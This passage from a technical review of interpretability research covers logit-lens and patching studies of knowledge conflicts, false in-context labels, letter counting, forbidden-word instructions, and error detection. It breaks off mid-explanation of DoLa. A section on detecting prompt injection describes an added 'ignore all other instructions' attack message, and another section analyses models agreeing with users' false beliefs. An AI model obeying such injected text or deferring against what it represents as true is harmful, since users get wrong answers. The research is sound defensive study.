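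This is good evidence that the heads don't specifically detect false statements, although the effect is smaller with true statements than with false ones. Strengthening the heads fivefold left the true answer ahead on nearly 90% of prompts, while the false answer lost its lead on about half. The heads could be somewhat selective, or the same reduction could change fewer winners because the true answer has a larger lead when the prompt and the model's memory agree. Comparing how much the heads lower the logits of true and false answers at their normal strength would distinguish these possibilities. Campregher and colleagues tested random heads only on prompts with false statements, so part of the fall in true answers could come from altering any heads at all.

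Dotsinski and colleagues have further evidence that the heads affect copying. They replaced the repeated sentence with a question: "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. What company developed iPhone? Answer:". The table gives the number of prompts on which GPT-2 small chose each answer, excluding prompts on which the unmodified model gave neither answer.

| Prompt | Attention of the two heads | Fact | Prompt's answer | Neither |
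|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sentence | normal | 304 | 5,794 | 0 |
| Repeated sentence | multiplied by five | 2,722 | 3,177 | 199 |
| Question | normal | 2,158 | 2,171 | 0 |
| Question | multiplied by five | 2,751 | 175 | 1,403 |

The question format alone raised the fact's share from 5% to 49.8%, about as much as strengthening the heads did. Both formats contain the same false claim, but with a question the model can no longer finish a sentence it has just read. In the last row, the prompt's answer lost 1,996 prompts and the fact gained only 593 of them. Dotsinski and colleagues report a factual share of 94% for this row, but that leaves out the 1,403 prompts on which some third word won, and the share is 64% when they are included. Heads that recalled facts would not produce so many third words, but heads that only lower the score of "Google" would, because the token with the next-highest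 score then wins.

Changing the form of the sentences has a similar effect. With the original pair, the fact won on 412 of 10,000 prompts. When Campregher and colleagues changed only the first sentence, to "Consider iPhone. It was developed by Google.", the fact won on 2,186. When both sentences had the "Consider" form, it won on 45.

### How far the findings carry over

The word before the colon matters less than the sentence format. GPT-2 small gave the fact on 1.9% of prompts when "Review" replaced "Redefine", and on 6.4% when "Assess" did. Strengthening the two heads raised this share for every word that Dotsinski and colleagues tried, to between 31% and 50% depending on the word.

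Subject area matters more. Even with the heads strengthened, the fact won on most prompts in only three areas, all related to vehicles, computers and the internet. In Pythia-6.9B, Campregher and colleagues found a head in layer 24 that favours the prompt's answer when the answer is a place and the fact when it is a language. Its contribution to the lead averages 0.03 over all prompts, so a search based on averages would miss it.

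A head's role can also change with the length of the false claim. In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) removed heads from Gemma-2b one at a time. After a single false sentence, removing any of four heads raised the probability of the prompt's answer by 0.11 to 0.18. When a whole paragraph supported the claim, removing two of those heads lowered it, by 0.13 and 0.17. The effects of removing several heads together didn't simply add up. On such paragraphs, removing the three heads that most suppressed the fact raised its probability from 0.03 to 0.24, but removing ten raised it only to 0.14.

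The method of Ortu and colleagues largely failed in Llama 3.1 8B. Dotsinski and colleagues found one head that strongly favours the prompt's answer and several that weakly favour the fact. Switching off the first head, or strengthening the best two that favour the fact, only raised the fact's share from 15% to at most 22%. The logit lens showed practically nothing for the first 15 layers, and about half of each answer's final logit appeared in the very last layer. Either the competition is spread over many heads in this model, or the lens misses the heads that matter.

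Later evidence better supports the division between attention and feed-forward layers. In *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2025) showed two models pictures of absurd scenes, such as a wolf howling at the sun, followed by text such as "The wolf is howling at the". In LLaVA-NeXT-7B, the picture cut the probability of "moon" from 78% to 17% and raised that of "sun" to 26%. Attention components tended to favour the picture's answer and feed-forward components the usual one, most strongly in the last layers.

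Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, repeated the capitals experiment on 31 models, including Qwen3 and Ministral-3. In every family, the two answers separated clearly under the logit lens only in the second half of the network. Larger models again tended to rely more on memory. A country's frequency had an effect in 17 of the 31 models but not in Qwen3-14B or Qwen3-32B, perhaps because these models were trained on so much text that they learned even rarely mentioned capitals well.

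The wording of the question had a far larger effect. After a false statement, Qwen3-14B almost never gave the memorised capital when asked "What is the capital of Poland?", but gave it 95% of the time when the prompt continued with "Of course, the capital of Poland is". A result from a single prompt format is therefore weak evidence of whether a model generally follows its memory or the prompt.

Fouilhé and colleagues also changed the false statement to "The capital of Poland is not London". The smallest Pythia model tested still preferred the named city about as often as before. In the largest, with 12 billion parameters, the preference for that city fell by 42 percentage points. Small models seem to copy a city largely regardless of what the sentence claims about it, which is another reason to doubt that their suppressing heads respond to whether a statement is true.

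### Contests that the last position doesn't show

Two studies from autumn 2026 describe processes that a search like the one on Llama would miss. In the first, *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, which concerns an earlier token position, Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026) studied models that accept both text and images. They gave the model a false statement about, say, a building, then asked about the building by name or with a photograph.

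To find out what the false statement does, they blocked attention from the building's name in the question to the statement. This made the memorised answer much stronger. When they kept the block but held the feed-forward outputs at the name's position at their values from the normal run, most of the gain disappeared. So the false statement normally works by weakening the feed-forward layers' recall of the fact. In this case the *fact* is suppressed, early on and at the name's position. At the last position, this would look like a fact whose logit never rose much.

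When the question shows a photograph of a building instead of naming it, the model needs more layers to identify the building, so the suppression of the memorised answer comes too late. Gemma-3-12B gave the memorised country for 2% of named buildings and 83% of photographed ones. To test whether timing was the cause, Paraselli and colleagues took the photograph's representation from a late layer and inserted it at the first layer, which left the model more layers to connect it with the false statement. The share of memorised answers fell close to that for named buildings.

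The second process takes place in directions that the unembedding almost ignores, similar to those into which entropy neurons write. Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026), in *What LLMs Do in the Shadows*, took the 5% of directions with the least influence on the logits and shuffled their contents between token positions in layers 20 to 23 of Qwen3-8B, leaving the rest of the residual stream unchanged. When a passage contradicted a known fact, the shuffling reduced the share of questions on which the model preferred the passage's answer from 88% to 22%. Shuffling other directions, chosen to harm general prediction equally, reduced it only to 81%.

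Recall without a passage barely changed, and accuracy on questions about cities went from 100% to 99%. The shuffling also raised the memorised answer no more than it raised an unrelated wrong answer of the same kind, so these directions seem to help the model use the passage rather than hold back its memory. The effect was weaker in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where the figure fell from 83% to 65%. The information that Kuleshova and colleagues disturbed has almost no score under the logit lens at its own layer, yet it decided which answer won on most of Qwen's prompts. Patching the whole state at each layer from a run with a true passage into a run with a false one would include these directions and show where the passage's influence enters.

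## When the wrong candidate wins in the last layers

On some prompts, the right candidate leads in the middle layers of a model, or is at least recoverable from the model's states, but a wrong one wins at the end. This does not necessarily mean that the model knew the answer and said something else. Researchers have closely studied three such cases: worked examples with false labels, counting the letters in a word, and instructions not to use a certain word. "Right" means something different in each, as it also does for prompts that contradict a learned fact.

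### Worked examples with false labels

A model can pick up a task from examples in its prompt. If the prompt gives several film reviews, each followed by "Positive" or "Negative", and then an unlabelled review, the model usually labels it. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) studied what happens when the example labels are wrong. The models they used are now several generations old, but later work on reversals in the late layers still builds on the study.

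The experiments used 14 text-classification datasets and 11 models with up to 20 billion parameters. Each prompt contained up to 40 examples. In the false version of a prompt, every text of one class had the same wrong label, so in a two-class review task, all the positive reviews would be labeled "Negative" and all the negative ones "Positive". For two-class tasks, an answer counted as right if the true label's probability was above its median for the dataset, which corrects for a model's general preference for one label.

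In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, logit-lens accuracy was similar with true and false examples through the early layers. The two accuracies diverged between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. Halawi and colleagues call this point the critical layer. After it, accuracy kept rising with true examples and fell with false ones.

The table gives the average accuracy with false examples, in percent. Each figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points. "Late" means after layer 30 in GPT2-XL, layer 16 in GPT-J and layer 32 in GPT-NeoX.

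| Model | Intact | Late layers removed | Only late attention heads removed | Only late feed-forward parts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 42.0 | 44.6 | 46.1 | 42.9 |
| GPT-J | 37.4 | 47.7 | 47.6 | 38.0 |
| GPT-NeoX | 45.2 | 46.1 | 44.4 | 44.8 |

The late attention heads cause most of the drop in accuracy in GPT-J's late layers. Removing all the layers after layer 16 raises accuracy from 37.4% to 47.7%, but this is the same computation as applying the logit lens after layer 16, so it adds nothing to the layer-by-layer results. Removing only the late heads is a separate test, because the late feed-forward parts still run. This raises accuracy almost as much as removing the whole layers, while removing only the late feed-forward parts has very little effect.

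GPT-NeoX gains only 0.9 points, which is less than the standard error, and removing its late heads doesn't help. Stopping at layer 27 instead beat the full model on most datasets, so the choice of layer matters. But the large gain in GPT-J is not typical of the three models.

Much of the harm from false examples also arises before the late layers. With true examples, GPT-J scored 65.5% intact and 64.0% without its late layers. The false examples therefore lowered the score by 28 points in the full model and by 16 points at layer 16, so more than half of the gap was present before any of the removed layers ran.

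### Heads that copy the wrong label

An induction head finds an earlier passage that resembles the current one and copies what came next. Halawi and colleagues looked for heads that do this with false labels. Their score for a head takes the attention that it pays to the labels of earlier examples from the same class as the new input, and subtracts its attention to the other labels, scaled for the number of classes:

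score = [attention to same-class labels] − [attention to other labels] / (number of classes − 1)

The score was computed on a toy task of sorting objects into plants, sports and animals. In one prompt, the examples label tomato, garlic and kale as "sport". When the new input is "beet", a high-scoring attention head attends to those three labels.

The five highest-scoring heads in GPT-J, about 1% of the total, raised the false label's logit by 6.5 more than the true label's on the toy task. For random sets of five heads, the average difference was close to zero. Halawi and colleagues called the five heads "false induction heads". Zeroing them closed 38.9% of the accuracy gap between true and false examples, averaged over the 14 datasets, with only a small loss of accuracy on true examples. Zeroing five random heads barely helped. The researchers chose the heads on the toy task and tested them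 on other data, so the result can't be explained by choosing heads to fit the test data.

The heads leave about three fifths of the gap unexplained. Some of the rest may come from heads the search missed. Halawi and colleagues point out that zeroing heads can also lower accuracy by pushing the state outside its normal range.

The pattern also depends on wording. For ten of 15 phrasings of the same film-review task, accuracy under false labels rose and then fell. For four it did not, and for the remaining one GPT-J did poorly even with true labels.

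A prompt that labels every positive review "Negative" could be defining a code, in which case a model that follows it has made no mistake. Halawi and colleagues tested part of this idea by replacing the two words with "A" and "B". If GPT-J only learned an arbitrary code, its accuracy should change across the layers in the same way with words and with letters. But accuracy in the middle layers rose above chance only with the words. The middle layers evidently use the ordinary meaning of "Positive", while the late heads copy whatever label the examples supply. This explains why the layers favor different answers, but it doesn't show that any part of the model treats the copied label as false.

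### Near-perfect accuracy that may be a bias

A more recent experiment seems to show a much cleaner reversal. Liu (2026, *In-Context Fixation*) gave models eight examples all labeled "cat", followed by a description of a dog. In Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers, the logit lens ranked "dog" above "cat" on nearly 100% of prompts at layers 9 to 11, but on 0% by layer 14. Liu concludes that the model computes the right answer and then overrides it.

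However, Liu scored only prompts whose right answer is "dog". If the lens favours "dog" over "cat" at those layers whatever the prompt, accuracy will also reach 100%. This is a serious possibility, because accuracy also fell from nearly 100% in the middle layers to 49% at the end on the control prompts, whose balanced labels shouldn't mislead the model. Liu replies that any bias of the lens affects both conditions equally. An equal bias wouldn't change the difference between the conditions, but it could produce the high score they share, which is Liu's evidence that the model had computed the answer. Applying the same lens to descriptions of cats would show whether the states distinguish the two animals. If they do, "cat" should lead on nearly all of those prompts at layers 9 to 11.

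Liu used activation patching in Pythia-1B to copy the attention outputs of three layers from a control run into the run with eight "cat" labels. This raised the probability of "dog" from 0.048 to 0.431, close to the control run's 0.443. The result shows which layers transmit the influence of the examples. But the support for "dog" came from the control run, so the test can't show whether the misled run contained any.

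Liu's other results limit what false induction heads can explain. Removing the heads that contributed most to "cat" did not bring "dog" back, unlike the partial recovery in GPT-J. Liu also labelled the examples with five meaningless words, such as "foo" and "nit", in random order. Four models then gave these words a combined probability of 42% to 67%, and gave "dog" less than 0.2%. A false induction head copies the label paired with the input's class, but here the labels had no relation to class. The models seem to limit their predictions to words that have appeared in the label position, which is more general than copying one wrong answer.

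### What a probe finds when a model miscounts letters

The second contest is over letter counts, which are easy to check. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, gave models 10,000 prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". The prompts were balanced between the answers 1, 2 and 3, so guessing scores 33%. Models from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families scored close to that. Qwen and Gemma mostly answered "1" whatever the word, while the Llama models spread their answers almost evenly. Versions with 7 to 9 billion parameters did no better, and versions trained to follow instructions reached only about 40%.

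To look for the count inside the models, Datta and colleagues trained probes. A probe is a small classifier that takes an internal state as input. Theirs is linear: it multiplies the state h by a learned matrix W with one row per possible count, and picks the count with the highest score in

z = W h

Datta and colleagues trained one probe per letter and layer, and tested each on words outside its training data. At the last token of the word, the probes were over 80% accurate at most layers in all the models. At the last position of the prompt, where the model predicts its answer, accuracy in Qwen2.5-3B stayed below 80%. The probes could also recover the count on prompts that the model got wrong. The researchers conclude that the models compute the answer but fail to output it.

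A successful probe proves that some weighted sum of the numbers in the state separates the counts, but not that the model worked out the count, because the probe may do that itself. Suppose the state at the end of a word records only which pieces the word contains. During training, the probe can learn how many p's each piece has. A linear classifier can add these numbers, so the probe would give good answers for new words made of familiar pieces, even if the model never added them.

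Datta and colleagues did not use the standard control, which retrains the probe on random labels to measure how much it can memorise. They argue that testing on unseen words already rules out memorising. That is reasonable, but the probe could still be adding up information from the individual word pieces, which works on unseen words too. A more useful comparison would be a probe given only the list of word pieces and not the model's state. If it did as well, we could conclude little about the model from the 80% result.

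The figure also averages over easy and hard letters. For each letter, the probes only had to distinguish between zero and the counts for which at least 1,000 words were available. For a rare letter such as "q", that may amount to detecting whether the letter occurs at all. The models had a different task, because the answer to their prompts was never zero.

### Whether the last layers suppress the right count

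For the trajectory, Datta and colleagues used the logit lens on about 100 prompts that the model answered wrongly. At each layer they measured

gap = probability of the model's final answer − probability of the right count

In Qwen2.5-3B, the feed-forward part of the second-to-last layer widened the gap by about 4 percentage points. The last layer's attention heads added 9 points, and its feed-forward part added 8. In Llama-3.2-3B, the last feed-forward part produced almost all of the late change, about 7.5 points, while the last attention heads added only 0.2. Datta and colleagues call these components negative and say they suppress the right count.

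The gap alone can't support that description. Both probabilities are close to zero in the early layers, and the wrong count wins on these prompts, so the gap has to start near zero and end above it. Like log-odds, the gap also grows whether the probability of the right count falls or that of the wrong one rises. Suppose the last layer raises the probability of "1" from 0.10 to 0.40 and that of the right answer, "2", from 0.05 to 0.18. The gap grows by 17 percentage points, although the probability of "2" more than triples and the odds between the two hardly change.

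These invented numbers match the published ones for Qwen. Datta and colleagues also report that the last layer raises the model's habitual answer by about 30%. If that figure is in percentage points and comes from the same prompts, the right count also gained about 13 points, because the gap widened by only 17. The last layer would then mainly promote "1", and the right count would lose even though its probability rose. Plotting the logits of "1" and "2" separately would show whether this is correct.

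Datta and colleagues did the activation patching on other prompts, using only pairs in which the run that supplied the states favoured the right count. For a model that nearly always answers "1", these are probably mostly prompts where "1" is right. No single head carried the letter information to the last position. Patching in head 4 of layer 32 in Qwen2.5-3B did make the right count less likely, by 10 to 15% of the difference between the two runs. This is some evidence that a component suppresses the right count, but it doesn't identify the cause of the errors. To look for the cause, one could replace the output of the last feed-forward part with its average on the failed prompts and count how many answers become right.

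### Forbidden words

In the third contest, the most natural next word is the one that should lose. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 2,500 questions, each with an obvious one-word answer. One version of each prompt added an instruction not to use that word. Rana sampled 16 answers per prompt, 40,000 in all.

The strongest influence that Rana measured was how probable the word had been without the instruction. Call this prior probability P₀. When P₀ was below 0.2, the model used the forbidden word in 5% of answers, and when it was 0.8 or more, in 44%. A fitted curve summarises the relation:

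probability of a violation = 1 / (1 + exp(2.95 − 2.76 · P₀))

The curve describes averages well but individual prompts poorly. Many words with a high prior probability never appeared in the answers, so something else determines whether the model succeeds on those prompts.

Rana compared trajectories for prompts in the same range of P₀. A prompt counts as a failure if the model's most probable answer, chosen without random sampling, contains the forbidden word. Nearly any other word would be acceptable, so the forbidden word has no single correct rival. Rana therefore tracked the probability of the forbidden word's first token under the logit lens instead of log-odds.

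That probability was close to zero up to layer 21 of the model's 28 layers (numbered 0 to 27). Without the instruction, it then rose in the same way in both groups, to 0.94 in failures and 0.93 in successes when P₀ was at least 0.8. With the instruction, it kept rising in failures and ended at 0.86, but in successes it peaked around layer 25 and fell to 0.22. This is still high for a word the model avoids, probably because other words can begin with the same token. The instruction lowered the probability of the whole word by 0.90 in successes and 0.19 in failures.

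Part of this difference follows from how Rana defines failure. A prompt fails when the forbidden word wins, which requires a high final probability. Sorting prompts by outcome therefore guarantees that the two groups differ at the end, even if the instruction's effect varied purely by chance, as Rana acknowledges. The definition doesn't explain why the groups look identical without the instruction, or why they separate only in layers 22 to 27. But an earlier separation could be hard to see when the probabilities are this close to zero.

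### How the instruction takes effect, and when it doesn't

Direct logit attribution shows how much the last layer contributed to the forbidden word's logit when the instruction was present and P₀ was at least 0.8.

| Part of layer 27 | Successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | +9.7 | +12.4 |
| Attention | −1.2 | −0.8 |

The feed-forward part promotes the forbidden word even when the model obeys, while attention weakly suppresses it. Feed-forward promotion accounts for 2.7 logits of the difference between obeying and disobeying, and attention's suppression accounts for 0.4. The total of about 3 logits is enough to change the word's odds by a factor of more than 20 against a rival whose logit the layer does not change. However, these figures cover only the forbidden word's logit, and the layer may raise many other tokens by a similar amount.

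For the causal test, Rana copied the state at the last position from a run without the instruction into the run with the instruction, one layer at a time. Copying the state after any of layers 0 to 17 had almost no effect. Copying it after layer 27 raised the word's probability by 0.38 in successes. Nothing runs after layer 27, so this last patch only reproduces the output of the run without the instruction and is not a causal test. But it does measure the full effect of the instruction, which can be compared with the effects at earlier layers.

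Patching the last position after layer 25 raised the probability by at most 0.07. The patched state came from a run without the instruction, yet the two remaining layers still lowered the probability by about 0.31 of the full 0.38. Information about the instruction can only have reached those layers from earlier positions, through attention. In successes, then, the last two layers are enough to apply most of the suppression. No single layer's attention output accounts for it, since replacing one changed the probability by at most 0.10. The feed-forward parts probably respond to what attention brings in.

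In failures, the same patch *lowered* the word's probability, by up to 0.15 at layer 24. Rana takes this as evidence that the instruction had primed the model, raising the word's probability by mentioning it. The choice of prompts exaggerates this effect. Rana ran the patching on 250 prompts spread evenly over five ranges of P₀, but 438 of the 624 failures in the full data have a P₀ of at least 0.8, and in that range the instruction lowered the word's probability even in failures. In the 62 failures with a P₀ below 0.2, it raised the probability by 0.41 on average.

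#### A signature that successes share

In 89.6% of failures and 92.6% of successes, the model attends more to "Paris" in the instruction than to the words "Do not". We would expect this pattern in failures if mentioning "Paris" primes the model to say it, but the pattern is just as common in successes, so it can't explain why some prompts fail. The first version of the paper didn't make this comparison for its types of failure, and the revised version withdraws attention as an explanation.

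A better sign of failure is whether the instruction raised the forbidden word's probability, which happened in 27.2% of failures and 12.8% of successes. In another 40% of failures, the instruction lowered the probability noticeably, but not enough to prevent the failure. In the remaining third, it changed the probability little.

The revision also corrected errors that directly affected the trajectories and the patching. The original code applied the final normalisation twice at the last layer and reused stored states that earlier patches had changed. Rana reran everything and added automatic checks, including that the lens at the last layer reproduces the model's output and that an empty patch has no effect. These two checks take little compute and would be worth running in any study of this kind.

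### Similar late changes with different causes

In all three contests the outcome changes near the end, but the components responsible are not the same.

| Contest | What should win | What happens late | Main components | Causal evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False examples, GPT-J | the true label | accuracy falls | heads that copy false labels | zeroing five heads closes 39% of the gap |
| Letter counting, Qwen2.5-3B | the true count | the habitual "1" pulls ahead | last attention and feed-forward parts | patching, but not on the failed prompts |
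| Forbidden words, Qwen2.5-7B | any other word | the forbidden word falls in successes and keeps rising in failures | feed-forward parts promote the word, attention lowers it | states from a run without the instruction change the outcome, mostly in the last two layers |

The late feed-forward layers have little effect in GPT-J, but they promote the habitual count in the letter task and the natural word in Rana's. Both are common or expected answers, whereas the false induction heads promote an answer that the prompt supplies. The wrong candidate can therefore win late because the model follows the prompt too closely or not closely enough.

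The forbidden-word trajectories also show that a late reversal is not necessarily an error. When the model obeys, the forbidden word rises until about layer 25 and then loses. Stopping the model at that layer would often make it output the forbidden word, whereas stopping GPT-J early when it is given false examples improves its answers. The shape of the curve alone is therefore not enough to tell whether a late reversal is a failure or the desired behaviour.

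### Did the model know the answer?

Halawi and colleagues started from the conjecture that a model given false examples "knows" the right answer but outputs a wrong one. Their results support a weaker claim. Without its late layers, GPT-J was right 47.7% of the time, and guessing would probably score above a third because six of the 14 datasets have only two labels. The late layers made the true label lose its lead on at least one prompt in ten, but on more than half of the prompts it was not leading at layer 16.

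There is a good case that a lens provides better evidence than a probe, because a probe can use any direction in the state, including ones the model ignores, while the logit lens uses the directions from which the model itself will decode its output. But as Lincroft and colleagues warn, the lens shows what information is present at a layer, not what the model uses or will say. A token can also lead because it is a default prediction, as "dog" may be in Liu's experiment.

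If removing a component makes the right candidate win, that is stronger evidence, because it shows that the component decided the outcome. Removing the five heads in GPT-J provides this evidence for part of the gap. The letter-counting study does not yet provide it. The question hardly arises in Rana's case, because there is no particular right answer, only an instruction for the model to apply.

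#### Facts that Minerva states only when asked

A more ordinary test of knowledge, which requires no access to internal states, is to check whether the model gives the right answer to other prompts. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, Davide and Collovà (2026) applied this test to Minerva-7B, an Italian model with 32 layers. They presented a falsehood about each of 25 facts in five ways. When the prompt stated the falsehood openly and then asked for the truth, the model got one to four of the 25 facts wrong. When the question took the falsehood for granted, as in "How many inhabitants does London, capital of France, have?", the model answered as if it were true for 18 of them.

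The model can usually say that Paris is the capital of France, so in the everyday sense it knows the fact, though it usually doesn't state it when the question is about something else. But knowing the fact doesn't show that "Paris" competed with "London" while the model was answering the question about inhabitants, which didn't require a choice between them.

Davide and Collovà looked for such competition with the Jacobian lens in layers 19 to 29. On 25 of the 29 errors across all five ways of asking, the true word was among the top ten at some layer in this range, but it ranked first on only five of the errors. Since this lens also picks up words merely associated with a question, we would also need to know how often other related words, such as "Lyon", reach the top ten on the same prompts. The attention signature failed when compared with the same kind of base rate.

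They then removed the direction of the false word from the state at all positions in those layers. This corrected 11 of the 25 answers, according to two annotators who didn't know which intervention had produced each answer. Removing a random direction, an unrelated word's direction or the true word's direction corrected none. Three answers got worse. The 44% success rate is uncertain because there were only 25 cases, 18 of them from one way of asking, but the contrast with the controls is clear.

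Davide and Collovà conclude from this result that the falsehood had been suppressing a truth the model already represented. Alternatively, removing "London" everywhere may leave the model with roughly "How many inhabitants does the capital of France have?", and it then retrieves "Paris" for the first time. Both explanations predict the same corrections. To distinguish them, one could remove the direction of "Paris" early in the range and the direction of "London" only in later layers. If the answer still became "Paris", the model must have retrieved it afresh.

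In the same study, a probe trained to tell true premises from false ones was 77% accurate at layer 10, but removing its direction corrected none of the 25 answers. Davide and Collovà take this as proof that a property can be easy to decode without influencing the output. They are right about the principle, but their test is weak evidence for it because they removed the direction in layers 19 to 29, where probes were only about 61% accurate, and not at layer 10.

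#### Agreeing with a user's mistake

In the strongest sense of "knew", the model registers its answer as false while giving it. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* defends a version of this claim for models that agree with users' false beliefs. In Gemma-2-2B, the attention heads that respond most to false statements are nearly the same whether a user asserts the statement or the model judges it in isolation. Silencing the shared heads raised agreement with false beliefs from 28% to 81%, while accuracy at judging isolated statements barely changed, from 69% to 70%.

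The paper presents the second result as proof that the heads control deference and not knowledge. But the result also weakens the title's claim. If these heads carried the signal the model uses to recognise false statements, silencing them should have made it worse at doing so. Either other components carry the same signal, or the heads do something narrower, such as resisting what a user asserts. The same check on Qwen3-8B gave 50% before and after silencing the heads, which is what guessing would score if half the statements were false. The paper defines the signal as a direction that separates true from false assertions, and makes no claim about knowing or intent in any fuller sense.

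A model can often agree with a user's mistake without a reversal in its average trajectory across layers. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) used the logit lens to track the answer options on prompts where a user offers a wrong opinion, and found that models with about 7 billion parameters switched to the user's answer in the late layers. In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, the average trajectory of Gemma-2-2B had a middle-layer excess of 127%, which would indicate such a switch. The average trajectory of Llama-3.1-70B had no such excess, yet the model still agreed with false beliefs 39% of the time.

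A better test would compare two sets of wrong answers from the same model, one about facts it states correctly when asked plainly and one about facts it never gets right. If the "false" signal is present only in the first set, and strengthening it makes the model correct itself only in that set, the signal depends on what the model has learned. If the signal is equally strong in both sets, it more likely reflects something about the prompt, such as the user's tone or an unusual pairing of words.

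## Using trajectories to detect and correct wrong predictions

A detector uses a prediction's trajectory to flag it as doubtful, so that a person or another system can check it, while a correction method uses the trajectory to change the prediction. Detection only requires that wrong predictions tend to have different trajectories from right ones. Correction also requires picking the correct candidate.

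### Turning a trajectory into features

A detector has no access to the correct answer, so it can use the log-odds of the model's output token over its strongest competitor instead of those of the correct answer over its rival. In the invented Illinois model, these log-odds are −0.5, −1.5, −2.0, +0.5 and +1.5 across the five layers. Three numbers summarise the curve: the settling layer (4 out of 5), the number of overtakings (1) and the rise in log-odds over the last two layers (3.5). A logistic regression trained on predictions labelled right or wrong can learn a weight for each number and turn the weighted sum into a probability of error.

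*CHAIR* (2025) detects wrong predictions using six statistics of the layer-by-layer logits, and about fifteen labelled questions are enough to fit it. Using it to select answers improved results on MMLU and on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. *TriLens* (2026) applies the logit lens to the residual stream, the attention output and the feed-forward output of every layer. It uses the entropy of each decoded distribution as a feature instead of following particular candidates, so a 32-layer model yields 96 features.

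The last point of the curve measures the model's final confidence. A detector that uses the whole curve may get most of its accuracy from that one value, so it should be compared with a detector that uses only the last layer.

### Failed recall and injected instructions

*On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts* (Jiang, Qi and colleagues, 2024) studied facts that a model recalls with one wording but not with another. Llama-2-7B-chat correctly completed "The expertise of Isaac Barrow is in the field of" with "mathematics". When prompted with "What is Isaac Barrow's professional field? It is", the model answered that his field was not clear from the information provided.

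On most failed prompts, the right answer did not surface at any layer. At the layer where it most often ranked first, it did so on 31% of failed prompts, compared with 78% of successful ones. The output token's probability under the tuned lens typically jumped in the middle to late layers on successful prompts, whereas on failed prompts the token was often present from the early layers.

A simple classifier trained on these curves distinguished right outputs from wrong ones with 88% accuracy on Llama-2-7B-chat, using the logit lens and the tuned lens together. On Pythia-6.9B it reached 82%. But the study did not compare the classifier with final-layer confidence, and it split the curves into training and test sets at random, so different wordings of the same fact could appear in both.

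The classifier may also partly detect what kind of word the model outputs. In a sample of 200 errors, only about half named a wrong entity. The rest were irrelevant or expressed uncertainty, as in the Barrow example. Such replies often start with a common word like "not", and common words tend to lead early under the tuned lens whether or not the answer is wrong. Testing the classifier only on errors that name a wrong entity would remove this problem.

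Belrose and colleagues used trajectories to detect injected instructions, which are commands that an attacker hides in a prompt. They gave Pythia 12B nine tasks, with and without an added message to ignore all other instructions and print a particular wrong answer. They trained an outlier detector only on normal prompts, using the log-probabilities of the answer options at every layer under the tuned lens.

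Each detector's score is its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random attacked prompt as more suspicious than a random normal one. Guessing gives 0.5. The tuned-lens detector scored 0.99 or more on five tasks, including one where the attack cut accuracy from 67% to zero. It scored 0.64 on science questions where the attack cut accuracy only from 96% to 63%.

A baseline that used one middle layer did as well or better on eight of the nine tasks. It measured how far the layer's full state was from the states of normal prompts. Detecting this attack therefore doesn't require the full trajectory. Only the answer varied in the attack message, so the test doesn't show whether either detector would catch a differently worded attack.

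### Comparisons with final-layer confidence

Final-layer confidence is a stronger baseline when it is measured only on the tokens of the answer. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) tested how well the lowest logit among the tokens that Llama-8B-Instruct generated separated right answers from wrong ones. On mathematics questions, the AUROC was 0.75 over the whole response and 0.89 over only the answer tokens. On trivia, it rose from 0.74 to 0.79. A trajectory method that beats confidence measured over the whole response may therefore still do no better than confidence measured on the answer tokens.

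In *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) made a direct comparison on 1,000 yes-or-no questions about whether an object appears in a picture. They define the truth margin as the logit-lens score of the correct answer minus the highest score of any other token.

| AUROC for telling right answers from wrong | LLaVA-1.5-7B | PaliGemma-3B | Qwen2-VL-7B |
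|---|---|---|---|
| Final-layer confidence | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Truth margin | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Probe on the best single layer | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.97 |
| Agreement among ten sampled answers | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.79 |

The truth margin separates right predictions from wrong ones better than confidence does, but computing it requires the correct answer. At the last layer the separation is perfect by definition, because the margin is positive exactly when the model's top token is right. At earlier layers the margin shows how far the state already determines the outcome. It is therefore useful for studying the model, but not for flagging errors on questions whose answers nobody has checked.

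Once trained, the probe can be used without the correct answer, and it does much better on two of the models. But it uses the full state at one layer rather than a trajectory. Its advantage also depends on the data, and it beat confidence in only seven of twelve comparisons across four benchmarks and three models. On a general set of questions about pictures, PaliGemma's confidence scored 0.89 and the probe scored 0.80.

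The last layer also offers more than a single probability. *What do your logits know?* compared tuned-lens trajectories with an equal number of the highest final logits and found that both revealed a similar amount about the object in question, such as its colour. The study didn't test whether either could detect wrong answers, but it suggests that a trajectory detector should have to outperform a classifier given the same number of final logits.

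The results of Jiang, Belrose, Mann and their colleagues leave open whether a trajectory adds anything to well-measured confidence on new data. Jiang and colleagues' data would allow a good test because it covers many kinds of fact. One could train a classifier on trajectories from questions about capitals, test it on questions about people's native languages, and compare it with a second classifier that gets only the final-layer scores.

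### DoLa: subtracting an earlier layer

DoLa, which Chuang and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts from the idea that factual knowledge raises the right token mainly in the later layers, but sometimes not enough to make it win. The method therefore rewards tokens for how much they gained. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, describe how it chooses each token:

1. Decode the state after the last layer, and after each layer in a chosen range, with the logit lens.
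2. From that range, pick the layer P whose probabilities differ most from the last layer's.
3. Discard every token whose final probability is below a set fraction of the top token's, usually a tenth.
4. Score each remaining token by its final log-probability minus its log-probability at layer P, and apply the softmax.

With Δ for the log-odds between two tokens and L for the last layer, the fourth step gives

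new log-odds = Δ(L) − Δ(P)

So DoLa prefers whichever token gained on the other between layer P and the end, even if that token is still behind. The following invented logits show how this can help or hurt. (Subtracting logits gives the same ranking as subtracting log-probabilities.)

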